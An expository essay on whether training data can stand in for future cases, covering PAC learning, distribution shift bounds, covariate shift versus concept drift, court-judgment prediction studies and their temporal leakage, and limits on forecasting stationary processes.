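# Does the past stand in for the future? The training-distribution assumption in machine learning and automated decisions

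## The assumption, and how learning a distribution differs from predicting the future

A machine-learning model is a mathematical rule that a computer fits to records of past cases, such as loans or hospital stays. People then apply it to cases whose outcomes they do not yet know, as when a bank estimates which applicants will default. The method works only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the respects that matter to the prediction. Statisticians usually state this requirement as the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, which holds that every case, past or future, comes independently from one unchanging distribution. The training distribution, which gives the probability of each kind of case in the data used to fit the model, is then the same as the deployment distribution, which gives the probability of each kind where and when people use the model.

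Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Shifts are common, which raises the question of whether a learner can learn how future data will be distributed or can only carry past patterns forward. The answer depends partly on what "learning a distribution" means, because someone can know a distribution very well and still predict the next case badly.

### How a model is fitted, and what its test score measures

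The 2022 notes for MIT's introductory machine-learning course describe the usual procedure in two steps. First, a developer chooses a family of rules with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer searches for the parameter values that give the lowest average loss on the training cases. The loss is a penalty for each prediction. In the simplest scheme it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but different errors can have different penalties. In the notes' example of predicting heart attacks, the penalty for a missed attack is ten times the penalty for a false alarm. In the second step, the developer holds the parameters fixed and applies the rule to new inputs.

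The developer wants a rule with low risk, meaning low expected loss over all the cases that the distribution can produce. The average loss on the training cases serves as an estimate of risk, but it tends to underestimate it because the computer picked the rule for doing well on those cases. A rule that only memorised them would have a training error of zero and might be useless on anything else.

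Developers get around this by holding some cases back. In *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, Ratti describes how biologists do this in genomics when they want to find where in DNA the copying of a gene begins. They take sequences for which they already know the answer, fit a model to some of them, and treat the rest as unknown until they check the model's predictions against the answers.

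If the held-out cases come independently from the same distribution as the training cases, their average loss is a fair estimate of the risk, and ordinary sampling theory gives its precision. A model that errs on 50 of 1,000 test cases has an estimated risk of 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. The calculation doesn't account for time, so the estimate applies to next year's cases only if they come from the same distribution too.

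The essay *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning* distinguishes two kinds of generalisation that are often confused. The first is from seen to unseen cases, which requires that both come from the same source. The second is from the training data to the application, which is what people usually want and is much harder to achieve.

The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates the difference with a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, since they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else besides the disease. Testing it on a random tenth of those samples, held back from training, would have confirmed the excellent score but would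 not have shown how well the test would work on sick and healthy men of the same age. The company lost a significant sum of money.

### Valiant's two conditions

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave this kind of reasoning a mathematical form, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It rests on two conditions: the data must contain a regularity that the learner can detect, and new examples must come from the same source as the old ones. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), gives a compact version. The learner sees m examples, each an independent draw from some distribution D, along with the correct label for each. The true labelling rule belongs to a known class H of candidate rules. Suppose the learner finds any rule in H that fits all the examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ that rule will err on no more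 than a fraction ε of future cases from D, provided that

m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ),

where |H| is the number of rules in the class. With a million candidate rules, a tolerated error of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, 369 examples are enough. With a million times as many rules the figure rises only to 645.

The proof shows where the assumptions come in. A bad rule is one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases, so it agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the rule agrees with all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one agrees with all m examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m. Solving for m gives the formula. The definition of success assumes that the future matches the past, because a "good" rule is one that rarely errs under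 D, the same distribution that supplied the examples.

The theorem assumes little else. *The Design and Analysis of Efficient Learning Algorithms* (Schapire, 1991) describes the distribution in Valiant's model as "unchanging but unknown and arbitrary". The learner doesn't need to know anything about the distribution's shape, as long as it doesn't change.

In the other condition, "detect" means detect with a computation that someone could feasibly carry out, a requirement that Kearns, Li and colleagues stress in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*. Some regularities can't be detected this way. Cryptographers design ciphers so that an eavesdropper who has collected many coded messages still cannot decode the next one. The messages follow an exact rule that never changes, but the eavesdropper cannot work it out in a reasonable time, however many messages they collect. Valiant calls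 cryptography the flip side of learning in Carroll's interview *Leslie Valiant on Learning and Educability in Computers and People* (2024).

Aaronson considers the same-distribution condition the most serious limit on the theorem. It fits a student who prepares for an exam by working through last year's problems, but not a physicist who predicts a phenomenon unlike anything yet observed. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* gives students a more practical warning that the theory needs training and test examples to share a distribution, a condition that practice must often violate. According to Philosophy Now's review of the book *Probably Approximately Correct*, Valiant uses the same condition to criticize philosophers' thought experiments. These tend to involve very unusual cases, so one should expect judgement trained on ordinary life to do poorly on them.

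The training-distribution assumption faces the problem of induction, which the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Logic does not require the next raven to be black, however many black ravens someone has seen, and defending such inferences by their past success assumes the thing in question. For Hume, the missing premise is that nature is uniform. Ratti holds that machine learning relies on this premise and that it is too weak alone, because the future can resemble the past in indefinitely many ways. Aaronson gives a version of Nelson Goodman's riddle in which every emerald found so far fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards". *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) disputes that all inductions share one premise. It argues that each induction needs a specific assumption about its own subject,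 and that defending that assumption takes another induction, and so on without end. On this view, saying that data from a particular hospital are i.i.d. is a factual claim about that hospital, and it may well be false. Valiant told Carroll that computer science has solved the problem of induction by giving it one clear meaning under which it has an answer. That seems right, but the answer depends on an assumption, and Hume was asking what justifies such an assumption. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) still starts from the point that nobody can guarantee a priori that error on unseen data will be low.

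### Knowing a distribution, predicting under it, and predicting what comes

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and it has records of 1,000 past appointments. Established patients (group A) had 800 of these appointments and missed 80. New patients (group B) had the other 200 and also missed 80.

The clinic can estimate the distribution, which here consists of a few numbers. Group A accounts for 80% of appointments and misses 10% of them, while group B accounts for 20% and misses 40%. More records from the same source would make these estimates more precise. The MIT notes list this task, density estimation, as a problem in its own right that is sometimes a step towards prediction.

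Finding a predictor with low risk is a different task and can be easier. Suppose the clinic wants a yes-or-no forecast for each patient and considers all mistakes equally bad. Its best forecast is that everybody will turn up, because both groups miss fewer than half their appointments. That forecast is wrong 16% of the time. A clinic that badly misjudged the rates, say at 25% and 45%, would make the same forecast and have the same risk. Knowing the exact rates would not lower the risk, because no forecast based only on the patient's group can be wrong less than 16% of the time. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes risk.

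Even if the distribution stays the same, the next 100 appointments could easily include 10 missed ones or 22, and the records give little idea which patients will miss them. Valiant made a similar point to Carroll about AI in safety-critical work, saying that the guarantee of accuracy applies on average over many cases and is very weak for any single one. If the distribution changes, the 16% describes a situation that no longer exists. Low risk under the training distribution gives good results on future cases only if those cases follow that distribution or something close to it.

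### How much a shift can cost

Here, the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q are close when the total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is small. Both are distributions over cases, each consisting of an input and its outcome. TV(P, Q) is the largest absolute difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no possible cases in common. For a finite list of possible cases, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in each case's probability.

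For any predictor h whose losses lie between 0 and 1,

|risk of h under Q − risk of h under P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

When predictions are scored as right or wrong, an error is an event, so its probability cannot differ between P and Q by more than the largest gap for any event, which is the distance between them. For other losses, the risk rises most if every case that has become more common has a loss of 1 and every case that has become rarer has a loss of 0. The rise then equals the total probability that moved, which is the same distance.

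So a model with a 5% error rate under P, used where the distance is 0.10, errs on at most 15% of cases. The error rate reaches 15% if a new kind of case that the model always gets wrong replaces cases that it used to get right and that made up 10% of the total. If the new cases are easy for the model, the error rate may not rise at all.

The formula needs the distance as an input. The training data are a sample from P and include none from Q, since no one can train on cases that have not yet happened, so any figure for the distance has to come from an assumption or from data that arrive later. With no assumption linking P and Q, the distance could be anything up to 1, and the bound is uninformative. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs. If the photographs stay exactly the same but every label flips, so that cats now count as dogs and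 dogs as cats, a model that was wrong 5% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time. Someone who sees only the new photographs, without their labels, cannot tell whether the labels have flipped.

The i.i.d. assumption is the simplest link between P and Q. The MIT notes also mention processes in which each outcome depends on the one before, and processes that an adversary controls. A learner might also assume that the distribution changes by a fixed rule and try to learn that rule. Each of these alternatives drops the assumption that nothing changes, but still assumes that something stays the same.

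### Two kinds of shift

Suppose a practice near the clinic closes and many of its patients switch over. New patients now account for half of all appointments, up from a fifth. Group A still misses 10% of its appointments and group B still misses 40%, but the overall rate of missed appointments rises from 16% to 25%. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same.

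Then the clinic starts phoning new patients the day before their appointments, and group B's no-show rate drops to 20%. This is concept drift, because the relation between input and outcome has changed. The overall rate falls to 15%, close to the original 16%, so a manager who watched only that figure might conclude that things were back to normal. But the model still gives every new patient a 40% chance of not turning up, twice the actual rate.

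| | Original records | Mix changes | B's rate also falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of appointments, A / B | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Missed in group A | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Missed in group B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Missed overall | 16% | 25% | 15% |
| Model's estimate for group B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Model's squared error | 0.120 | 0.165 | 0.145 |
| Lowest possible squared error | 0.120 | 0.165 | 0.125 |

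The squared error in the table is the average squared difference between the model's probability and what happened, counting a missed appointment as 1 and a kept one as 0. It rises when the mix of patients changes, even though the model is still exactly right about both groups, because new patients are harder to predict and there are now more of them. It falls after the telephone calls, even though the model is now wrong. The clinic can detect this fault only by comparing the error with the lowest possible error, which requires new outcomes for each group.

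Total variation distance also fails to distinguish the two kinds of shift. The change in the mix of groups moves the distribution by 0.30, but the model's estimate for each group remains correct. The later fall in group B's rate moves the distribution by only 0.10, but it leaves the model's estimate for B at twice the true rate.

Covariate shift and concept drift also call for different corrections. For covariate shift, *Dive into Deep Learning* works through a standard method, which weights each old case by its probability under the new mix divided by its probability under the old one. For the clinic, that means a weight of 0.625 for each A record and 2.5 for each B record. The 80 missed appointments in A then count as 50 and the 80 in B count as 200, which gives the correct rate of 250 in 1,000, or 25%. The clinic needs to know only who is booking, so it can make this correction before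 any of the new appointments take place. The method fails for kinds of patient that never appeared in the old records, because there are no records to weight. It also fails for concept drift, because the old outcomes are themselves out of date. In that case the textbook recommends collecting new outcomes and continuing to update the model, which works tolerably well if the change is slow.

### Four questions to ask of a model

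Measuring a model's accuracy on old data leaves four questions about using it on new cases. One is what its builders assumed would stay constant, which they may never have written down. For the clinic, the assumption would be that a new patient this year is as likely to miss an appointment as a new patient last year.

The next question is whether the change was in the mix of cases, the relation between input and outcome, or both. Using the model may itself have caused the change. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the hypothetical example of a lender who finds that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more often than borrowers in trainers and starts approving loans on that basis. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, without being any more creditworthy than before.

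Whether anyone could have learned the change beforehand is usually the hardest of the four to settle. A shop's recommendation system that learned customers' tastes over the winter may still suggest Santa hats long after Christmas. Several years of sales records would have shown this seasonal change. But the clinic's own records could hardly have given any sign that the practice next door would close.

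Finally, relying on the model has consequences for the clinic and its patients. If the clinic has 500 appointments with new patients and books extra ones to fill the 200 gaps it expects based on its model, only about 100 gaps will appear and the waiting room will be crowded.

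## Predicting court judgments from earlier judgments

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and it publishes its judgments online in a fairly uniform format. Researchers can use them to compare working out the result of an old case left out of a model's training data with forecasting the result of a later case. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2019) tried both tasks with the same method in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*.

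### One court, two tests

They collected the admissible cases available in English on 11 September 2017 and built a separate model for each of nine articles of the Convention. They kept each judgment's account of the procedure and the facts, but removed the court's legal reasoning and decision because those parts often state the outcome. A program then counted words and short phrases, usually giving extra weight to those that appear in few cases. They used these counts to train a support vector machine, an algorithm that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, to tell violations from non-violations.

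The court finds a violation in most of the cases it considers. Under Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the collection held 1,230 violations and 170 non-violations, so a model that always predicted a violation would have been right 88% of the time. To keep the models from learning only to predict the more common outcome, the researchers trained them on equal numbers of violations and non-violations. This left between 64 and 916 cases per article, and guessing would be right half the time.

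At first the researchers ignored dates. They split each article's cases at random into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The average accuracy was 75%. They then took the three articles with the most cases, trained on judgments up to 2013 and tested on later ones. This is a backtest, which means training a model only on data up to a past date and scoring it on what happened afterwards. For a longer gap, they trained on judgments up to 2005 and tested on those from 2016–2017.

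| Training cases | Test cases | Article 3 (torture) | Article 6 (fair trial) | Article 8 (private life) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed years, full sample | Mixed years | 80% | 80% | 72% | 77% |
| Mixed years, smaller sample | Mixed years | 78% | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| Up to 2013 | 2014–2015 | 72% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Up to 2013 | 2016–2017 | 70% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Up to 2005 | 2016–2017 | 69% | 59% | 46% | 58% |

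The models' error rate rose from about a quarter to about a third on cases after 2013. A shortage of training cases doesn't explain the increase, because accuracy fell by only one point when the researchers cut the mixed-year sample to the size of the pre-2014 one.

The effect of a longer gap is less certain. The tests on later years used only 204 and 286 cases, so each average has a margin of error of about six points, and the difference between 68% and 66% could easily be chance. The fall to 58% is larger, but the training sets had also shrunk, from 350 cases to 144 for Article 8, and the researchers reported no comparison using training sets of equal size for this result. They suggest that the issues under Article 8, which covers private life and correspondence, had changed more than those under the other articles. That is plausible, although 46% accuracy on 56 cases is consistent with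 random guessing.

The models' accuracy depended on each phrase indicating the same outcome in later years as in earlier ones. This held only in part, and the experiment doesn't show why. The score could have fallen because new kinds of complaint reached the court (covariate shift) or because the court began to decide similar facts differently (concept drift). The researchers used equal numbers of each outcome in every period, so the results also don't show any change in how often the court finds violations.

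Turnover among the judges was one possible source of change. In a third experiment, models given only the judges' surnames reached 65% on average. Judges serve nine-year terms and cannot stand for re-election, so anyone could have known that a pattern tied to particular judges would lapse, though not what would replace it. The surnames may also have revealed which state was accused, since that state's own judge always sits on the case.

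### Later tests, and how information leaks into them

Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied a much more severe disruption, using 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions from three periods: before the war (2008–2013), after the annexation of Crimea (2014–2021), and since the full-scale invasion (2022–2026). Small language models learned to classify each claim as granted, partly granted or dismissed. Their score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and weights the three outcomes equally.

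The larger general-purpose model, trained on pre-war decisions, scored 68.2 on other pre-war decisions, 54.1 on the next period and 41.0 on the invasion period. When trained on invasion-period decisions instead, the same model scored 59.1 on that period, so about 18 points of the 27-point loss came from outdated training and about 9 from harder cases.

Ovcharov's explanation is that new law mostly adds to old law. A model trained on pre-war decisions has no examples of dismissals on martial-law grounds, while one trained on decisions from the invasion has examples of both old and new rules. This fits the finding that general-purpose models trained on the latest decisions also did well on the earliest ones. Continuing the larger model's training one period at a time, in date order, raised its score on the invasion period by 19 points, to about 61, without reducing accuracy on pre-war cases.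 But this required 120,000 decisions from the new period, which were not available when the invasion began.

Courts usually change more slowly than that. *ChronosLex* (T.Y.S.S, Vuong and Grabmair, 2024) used six legal classification datasets, two of them built from 11,000 European Court cases. It moved the cut-off date forward in steps because a single cut-off might coincide with an event such as Brexit or the pandemic. Models trained on recent cases did better than models trained on the same number of older ones, which suggests that recent judgments contain some information about where the law is heading. Training in date order helped on three of the datasets. On others, it made the models fit the latest period too closely, though methods for preserving earlier learning reduced this problem.

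Courts write judgments after reaching a decision, so a model tested on published judgments can be given information from after the forecast date. This fault, called temporal leakage, is another reason to treat the model's scores with care. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. They used a language model to pick out 200 phrases, 4% of those available to their classifier, that seemed to reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to". A classifier restricted to these phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had read the same case summaries.

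Removing the phrases before training barely lowered the score, and Watson and colleagues conclude that useful signals remain. Some giveaways may also have remained, because the language model's labels matched a law professor's only 53% of the time in a sample of 30 phrases.

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling argued that the facts in a European Court judgment are fixed years before the ruling, because the court sends them to the accused government. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that members of the same group later built, which makes its forecasts from documents the court publishes early in the proceedings. Watson and colleagues cite another study from the group in which performance fell when such documents replaced the judgments.

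The largest of these tests with a strict date order used 102,721 civil cases from the United States. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the latest 20%. A language model extracted information from each court filing, and the forecasting model could use only what was on record at that point. It chose between a win for the plaintiff, a loss and a settlement, and 61% of its forecasts were correct. Always predicting a loss, the most common outcome, would be right in 44% of all the cases. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right 95–97% of the time. Forecasting later cases from earlier ones can therefore work well for some disputes, but the study did not also train and test a model on cases from the same mix of years, so it cannot show how much the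 passage of time reduced accuracy.

The evidence on large general-purpose language models is limited. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent European Court cases on freedom of expression. It predicted 77% to 82% of the rulings correctly across three sets of instructions. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%, one case fewer than the best result. The model's training data ran to August 2025, after the court had published some of the judgments, so it may have memorized a few.

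Language models can also err by applying newer law to cases that the old law still governs. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), models scored above 70% on cases under the newer law but below 25% on cases still under the old. They did well on direct questions about the law, and a simple hint about which law applied at the time improved their results substantially.

### Should courts be this predictable?

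In *Law, Prediction and Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt thinks a constitutional democracy should want the gap between earlier and later judgments that makes a model less accurate on later cases, even though the drop in accuracy looks like a defect in the model.

Nobody can train a model on future judgments, so anyone who relies on its forecasts assumes that future cases will be distributed much like past ones. Hildebrandt uses "risk" for situations where that assumption is reasonable, such as games with fixed rules, and "uncertainty" for situations where the future distribution is unknown. Judging involves uncertainty because people anticipate the consequences of their actions and adjust.

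The rest of the argument is about the purpose of law. Legal concepts such as reasonableness can be read in more than one way, and the parties can contest whichever reading a court adopts. Courts develop the law through these disputes, so later judgments should differ from earlier ones in ways that a model trained on the earlier ones will miss. Highly accurate predictions could stifle this development. Hildebrandt adds that the law should change through interpretation, argument and deliberate decisions, not through faulty statistical inference.

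Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, uses the phrase "freezing the future and scaling the past" for the danger of legal rules written as computer code, and explicitly sets aside the prediction of judgments. Such code fixes in advance how a rule will apply. The two technologies can be combined, however. A welfare office might stop payments to everyone whom a model rates as probably committing fraud. Patterns from old cases would then decide new ones, without anyone interpreting the rule.

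An accurate forecast cannot by itself stop the law from changing, because it has no effect until somebody acts on it. Hildebrandt considers a court that tries to reduce its backlog by giving priority to cases the model rates as obvious violations. Suppose that a new kind of complaint resembles older ones that failed. The model ranks it low, the applicant waits for years or gives up, and the court has fewer chances to change its mind. The next model is then trained on a record with even fewer such complaints and looks more accurate than the last. This would be performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcomes it forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, but none of the studies above tested for it.

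The lack of future data does not make prediction impossible, since astronomers predict next year's eclipses without data from next year. A change in the law may also follow a pattern that dated judgments reveal, for example if a court that protected private letters went on to protect email and then text messages. Hildebrandt accepts that drift can be traced on the basis of past drift, which is far from saying that it can't be predicted. Much of what the European Court models learned also applied to later cases, since their accuracy remained well above 50% on the cases of 2014–2017.

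Judges and lawyers, like models, have only the past to learn from. A lawyer who talks a client out of a hopeless claim is also using old results to filter new cases. Lera and colleagues cite research showing that litigants and their lawyers tend to be overconfident about their chances. Lawyers may know of a pending bill or a recent dissenting opinion that doesn't appear in the facts of old cases, but a developer could give a model the same material.

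A judge who departs from precedent is making a decision and owes the parties reasons for it. Hildebrandt's argument is strong as an objection to letting a forecast replace that decision, but much weaker as an objection to a lawyer using a forecast to estimate what a court will do. Hildebrandt also wants people to be able to foresee the legal consequences of their actions, so not every difference between past and future judgments is welcome.

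### Slow fields and fast ones

Frank Fagan (2022), in *The Un-Modeled World*, is concerned more with where law can be predictable than with whether it should be. Fagan derives three limits on machine learning in law from Valiant's two conditions, a detectable regularity and an unchanged source of cases.

One limit is that some legal questions produce few cases. Fagan cites a rule of thumb that a model needs about 5,000 labelled examples per category to approach human performance, but only 2,379 of the prisoners released in Wisconsin in 2011 reoffended within three years. Some data can never exist, because nobody can observe whether a prisoner who was denied release would have reoffended. If judges jailed every defendant of above-average height, there would be no record of how tall people behave on release.

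This limit is real, but it would apply even if nothing changed over time. The figure of 5,000 is also not a minimum for useful results, since the European Court models reached 80% accuracy on mixed-year torture cases with 284 examples of each outcome.

People also react to rules. If Wisconsin builds a dam to protect 2,000 families from flooding, more families may move in because the area is now safe, and others may leave because the dam is ugly. Records from before the dam cannot be used to work out directly how many families will live there afterwards. To account for this, economists model what people want and how they would respond, and Fagan agrees that this helps until something unforeseen changes what people want.

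The last limit is innovation. Fagan imagines the Go champion Ke Jie changing the rules to allow captures only at the edges of the board. Ke would easily beat the program AlphaGo until it had retrained. Legal settings change similarly. A model might learn that larger prison yards reduce violence, but then a pandemic might lead prisoners to keep their distance voluntarily.

Fagan concludes that machine learning suits fields of law that are closed or slow to change, and that people will remain central in the others. He also considers the reply that developers can keep updating the model, adding or dropping variables and retraining it as errors appear. He accepts that each update will work for a while, but holds that no amount of engineering can make a model adapt to a change before it happens.

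The tests on later cases mostly support this. Retraining recovered much of the lost performance in Ukraine, and recent cases were more useful than old ones in *ChronosLex*. Fagan's point about innovation rules out perfect prediction, but a model can be useful without being perfect. How much accuracy models lose each year in a given field needs to be measured.

The advice to use machine learning in slow-changing fields is also harder to follow than it sounds, because a developer can know only that a field has changed slowly so far. In 2013 the Ukrainian civil courts had had years of stable procedure, but a developer who expected that stability to continue would have been wrong within months.

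### Learning about a population instead of a distribution

The discussion so far has assumed that court cases have a distribution, which may change. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, reject this assumption for data about people. They object to the standard picture, in which a true probability distribution generates the data and the learner tries to approximate it, but accept it as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and random-number generators.

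Höltgen and Williamson argue that a distribution depends on a population, which somebody has to choose. The "true" chance that a court upholds a certain kind of complaint may depend on whether the population covers one year or ten. They illustrate this with models that predict incomes from US census data. In the four largest states, they compared models trained on 2017 alone with models trained on 2014–2017. Both were about equally accurate on 2018 data, but their predictions differed by at least 10% for around one person in ten.

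A second argument concerns detailed descriptions. Suppose that only three borrowers among millions have a particular profile, with a very high income and everything else in their favour, and that two of them happen to default. If the true probability of default for that profile is two-thirds, a lender should refuse the next such applicant. But one more borrower would move the figure to a half or three-quarters, so a sensible model uses the broader link between income and repayment instead. Höltgen and Williamson also object to talk of distribution shift, because such a figure could change by almost any amount from one year to the next. The problem is less serious when groups are large, as with the clinic's established and new patients.

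Their alternative is an urn that holds a finite number of real cases. A developer draws l of them as training data without putting any back, and k remain, where k is at least as large as l. The developer then picks a rule from a class with VC dimension h. This number measures how flexible the class is: it is the size of the largest set of cases that its rules could label in every possible way. Höltgen and Williamson prove that, provided l is greater than 2/ε, the share of possible draws in which any rule's error on the remaining cases differs from its training error by more than ε is below

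9 · (2l)^h / h! · e^(−ε²l/4).

With 50,000 training cases, a VC dimension of 10 and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, fewer than one draw in a billion is misleading. With 10,000 cases, the formula gives a number far above 1, which is of no use to the developer.

The mathematics closely follows a classical result by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, and a version of the key step turns into Vapnik's as k grows without limit. As in his result, more data help, and more flexible classes need more data. But the guarantee now covers actual cases whose outcomes someone may eventually see, so the developer has to say which cases those are. The guarantee is also stated as a count of draws, without assigning them probabilities. Reading the count as a probability requires the added assumption that every draw is equally likely.

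That assumption fails when the training data are the earliest cases. Suppose that, of ten cases, the first five ended in a violation and the last five did not. If five cases are drawn at random, 200 of the 252 possible samples contain two or three violations, close to the overall rate of 50%. Only one sample contains nothing but violations, and a forecaster working after the fifth case has exactly that sample, because the other five cases have not happened yet.

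The European Court experiment shows the same thing on a larger scale. When samples were drawn at random from mixed years, the models reached 76% accuracy. When they were trained on everything up to 2013, their accuracy on the next two years was 68%. The theorem holds in both cases, but it is about most possible draws, so we can't use it to tell whether the split by date is a typical one.

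## Stationary processes: learning the law without predicting every next step

A forecaster of court judgments has to cope with changes in the law and in the cases that reach the court. Suppose instead that a forecaster watches an endless sequence of symbols, such as wet and dry days, whose probability laws never change. The forecaster can learn the frequency of every pattern, but no method can guarantee good estimates of the next symbol's chances at every step, however long they watch.

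### What "never changes" means

A stochastic process is a sequence of random outcomes in which later ones may depend on earlier ones. It is stationary if every pattern has the same probability at any point in the sequence. Suppose each day in a town has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before, and the first day is equally likely to be wet or dry. Every day then has a 50% chance of being wet, and any three days in a row have a 32% chance of all being wet. The days are not independent, but these probabilities stay the same over time. If the town got wetter each decade, its weather would not be stationary.

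A stationary process is ergodic if the frequencies in a single, long enough run match these probabilities. The town's weather is ergodic, since about half the days in a long record are wet. If someone instead picks one of two bent coins at random and tosses it forever, the tosses are stationary but not ergodic. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Before the pick, every toss has a 50% chance of heads, but a long record will show heads about 90% or 10% of the time. This matters little to a forecaster, who only needs to know about the coin in use. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, point out that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones, so prediction doesn't really depend on ergodicity.

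For a stationary ergodic process, the frequency of any fixed pattern converges to its probability. Counting patterns is therefore enough to learn the distribution, which is a different goal from having low risk under it or predicting the next case. Counting is also enough for prediction when the process has a short memory of known length. In the town, only today's weather matters for tomorrow's, so the forecaster counts how often rain followed a wet day and how often it followed a dry day, and both frequencies converge to the right values. If the last ten days mattered, the same method would work, but it would take longer because there would be 1,024 possible histories to track. Prediction becomes difficult when the memory has no limit.

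### Cover's question

In 1975 the information theorist Thomas Cover asked, in two forms, whether someone who can learn the statistics of such a process can also predict it. Morvai and Weiss (2007) quote the question in *On Sequential Estimation and Prediction for Discrete Time Series* as "can we learn p fast enough?", where p is the probability of the next symbol given the symbols observed so far.

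In the backward form, the forecaster fixes one moment, say tomorrow, and digs ever deeper into the archives. The question is whether the estimate converges to the true probability of rain tomorrow given the entire past:

p̂(X₀ | X₋₁, …, X₋ₙ) → p(X₀ | X₋₁, X₋₂, …).

In the forward form, the record starts on some day and time runs on. The forecaster makes a new estimate every day, and the question is whether its error shrinks to zero and stays there:

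p̂(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ, …, X₁) − p(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ, …, X₁) → 0.

Both are meant to hold with probability 1. The forecaster has n symbols in each case, but the target is fixed in the backward form and changes every day in the forward form.

Donald Ornstein showed in 1978 that the answer to the backward question is yes, and Gusztáv Morvai later found a simpler method. Suppose the record ends 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 and the forecaster wants the chance that the next symbol is a 1. The last symbol is a 1, and a 0 followed the previous 1, so the forecaster writes down 0. The stretch from that previous 1 to the end of the record is 1 0 1. A 1 followed the most recent earlier occurrence of this pattern, so the forecaster writes down 1. The stretch from the start of that earlier occurrence to the end is all nine symbols, so the forecaster next looks for that sequence further back in the record. The estimate is the average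 of the symbols written down, which is one half so far.

Because the process is stationary, each noted symbol is as likely to be a 1 as tomorrow's symbol would be if the forecaster knew only the pattern just matched. As the patterns get longer, these probabilities approach the probability given the entire past, and averaging removes the random noise. But long patterns take an extremely long time to recur. Györfi and colleagues admit that the algorithms for this problem are "terribly unwieldy".

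### Why no method works at every step

The answer to the forward question is no. David Bailey proved this in a 1976 thesis, and Boris Ryabko gave a simpler argument in 1988, which Györfi and colleagues simplified again and wrote out in full. For any forecasting method, they construct a stationary ergodic process of 0s and 1s that defeats it. With probability at least 1/8, the method's estimate is wrong by 25 percentage points or more infinitely many times. The construction goes like this:

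1. A hidden counter moves from 0 to 1 and then to 2. From 2 onwards, a fair coin decides at each step whether it climbs by one or drops back to 0.
2. The forecaster sees only a label for each number. The numbers 0 and 1 have the label 0, and the even numbers from 2 upwards have the label 1. The designer of the process will choose the labels of 3, 5, 7 and so on.
3. Suppose the record begins with the counter at 0. Whatever labels the designer chooses, the sequence 0, 0, 1 appears only when the counter has restarted, so the forecaster can work out where the counter is.
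4. At some point the counter reaches 20 for the first time. It will now either drop to 0, which has the label 0, or climb to 21, which it has never visited during the record. The true chance that the next label is a 1 is 50% if 21 has the label 1, and zero if 21 has the label 0.
5. The designer knows the forecaster's method and so knows what it will estimate at this point. If the estimate is 25% or more, the label 0 makes it wrong by at least 25 points. If it is lower, the label 1 makes it wrong by more than 25 points. The estimate can depend on the route the counter took to 20, so the designer chooses the label that defeats the method on the more probable set of routes.
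6. The designer does the same for every other odd number from 3 upwards.

With probability 1/4, the counter is at 0 when the record begins. Each label makes the method fail in at least half of those cases, which gives the figure of 1/8.

The designer fixes all the labels before the run begins, so the process doesn't react to the forecaster and its laws never change. But the record can't contain the label of 21 until the counter reaches 21, and there is always another number the counter hasn't reached. The forecaster eventually learns each label by counting patterns, but not before first needing it.

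The theorem shows that each method has its own bad process, not that one process defeats every method. Someone who happened to guess the labels could give the right probabilities for this process at every step, but the Bayes risk would remain because the coin is fair.

The assumption that the set of symbols is finite also matters. Györfi and colleagues show that if there are infinitely many possible values, no method works at every step, even when the next value depends only on the latest one. The forecaster can always encounter a value it hasn't seen before.

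### Why the errors become rare

The counter reaches 20 about once in every million steps, so a run of a million steps includes only about ten first visits to an even number. Errors at those visits hardly affect the average.

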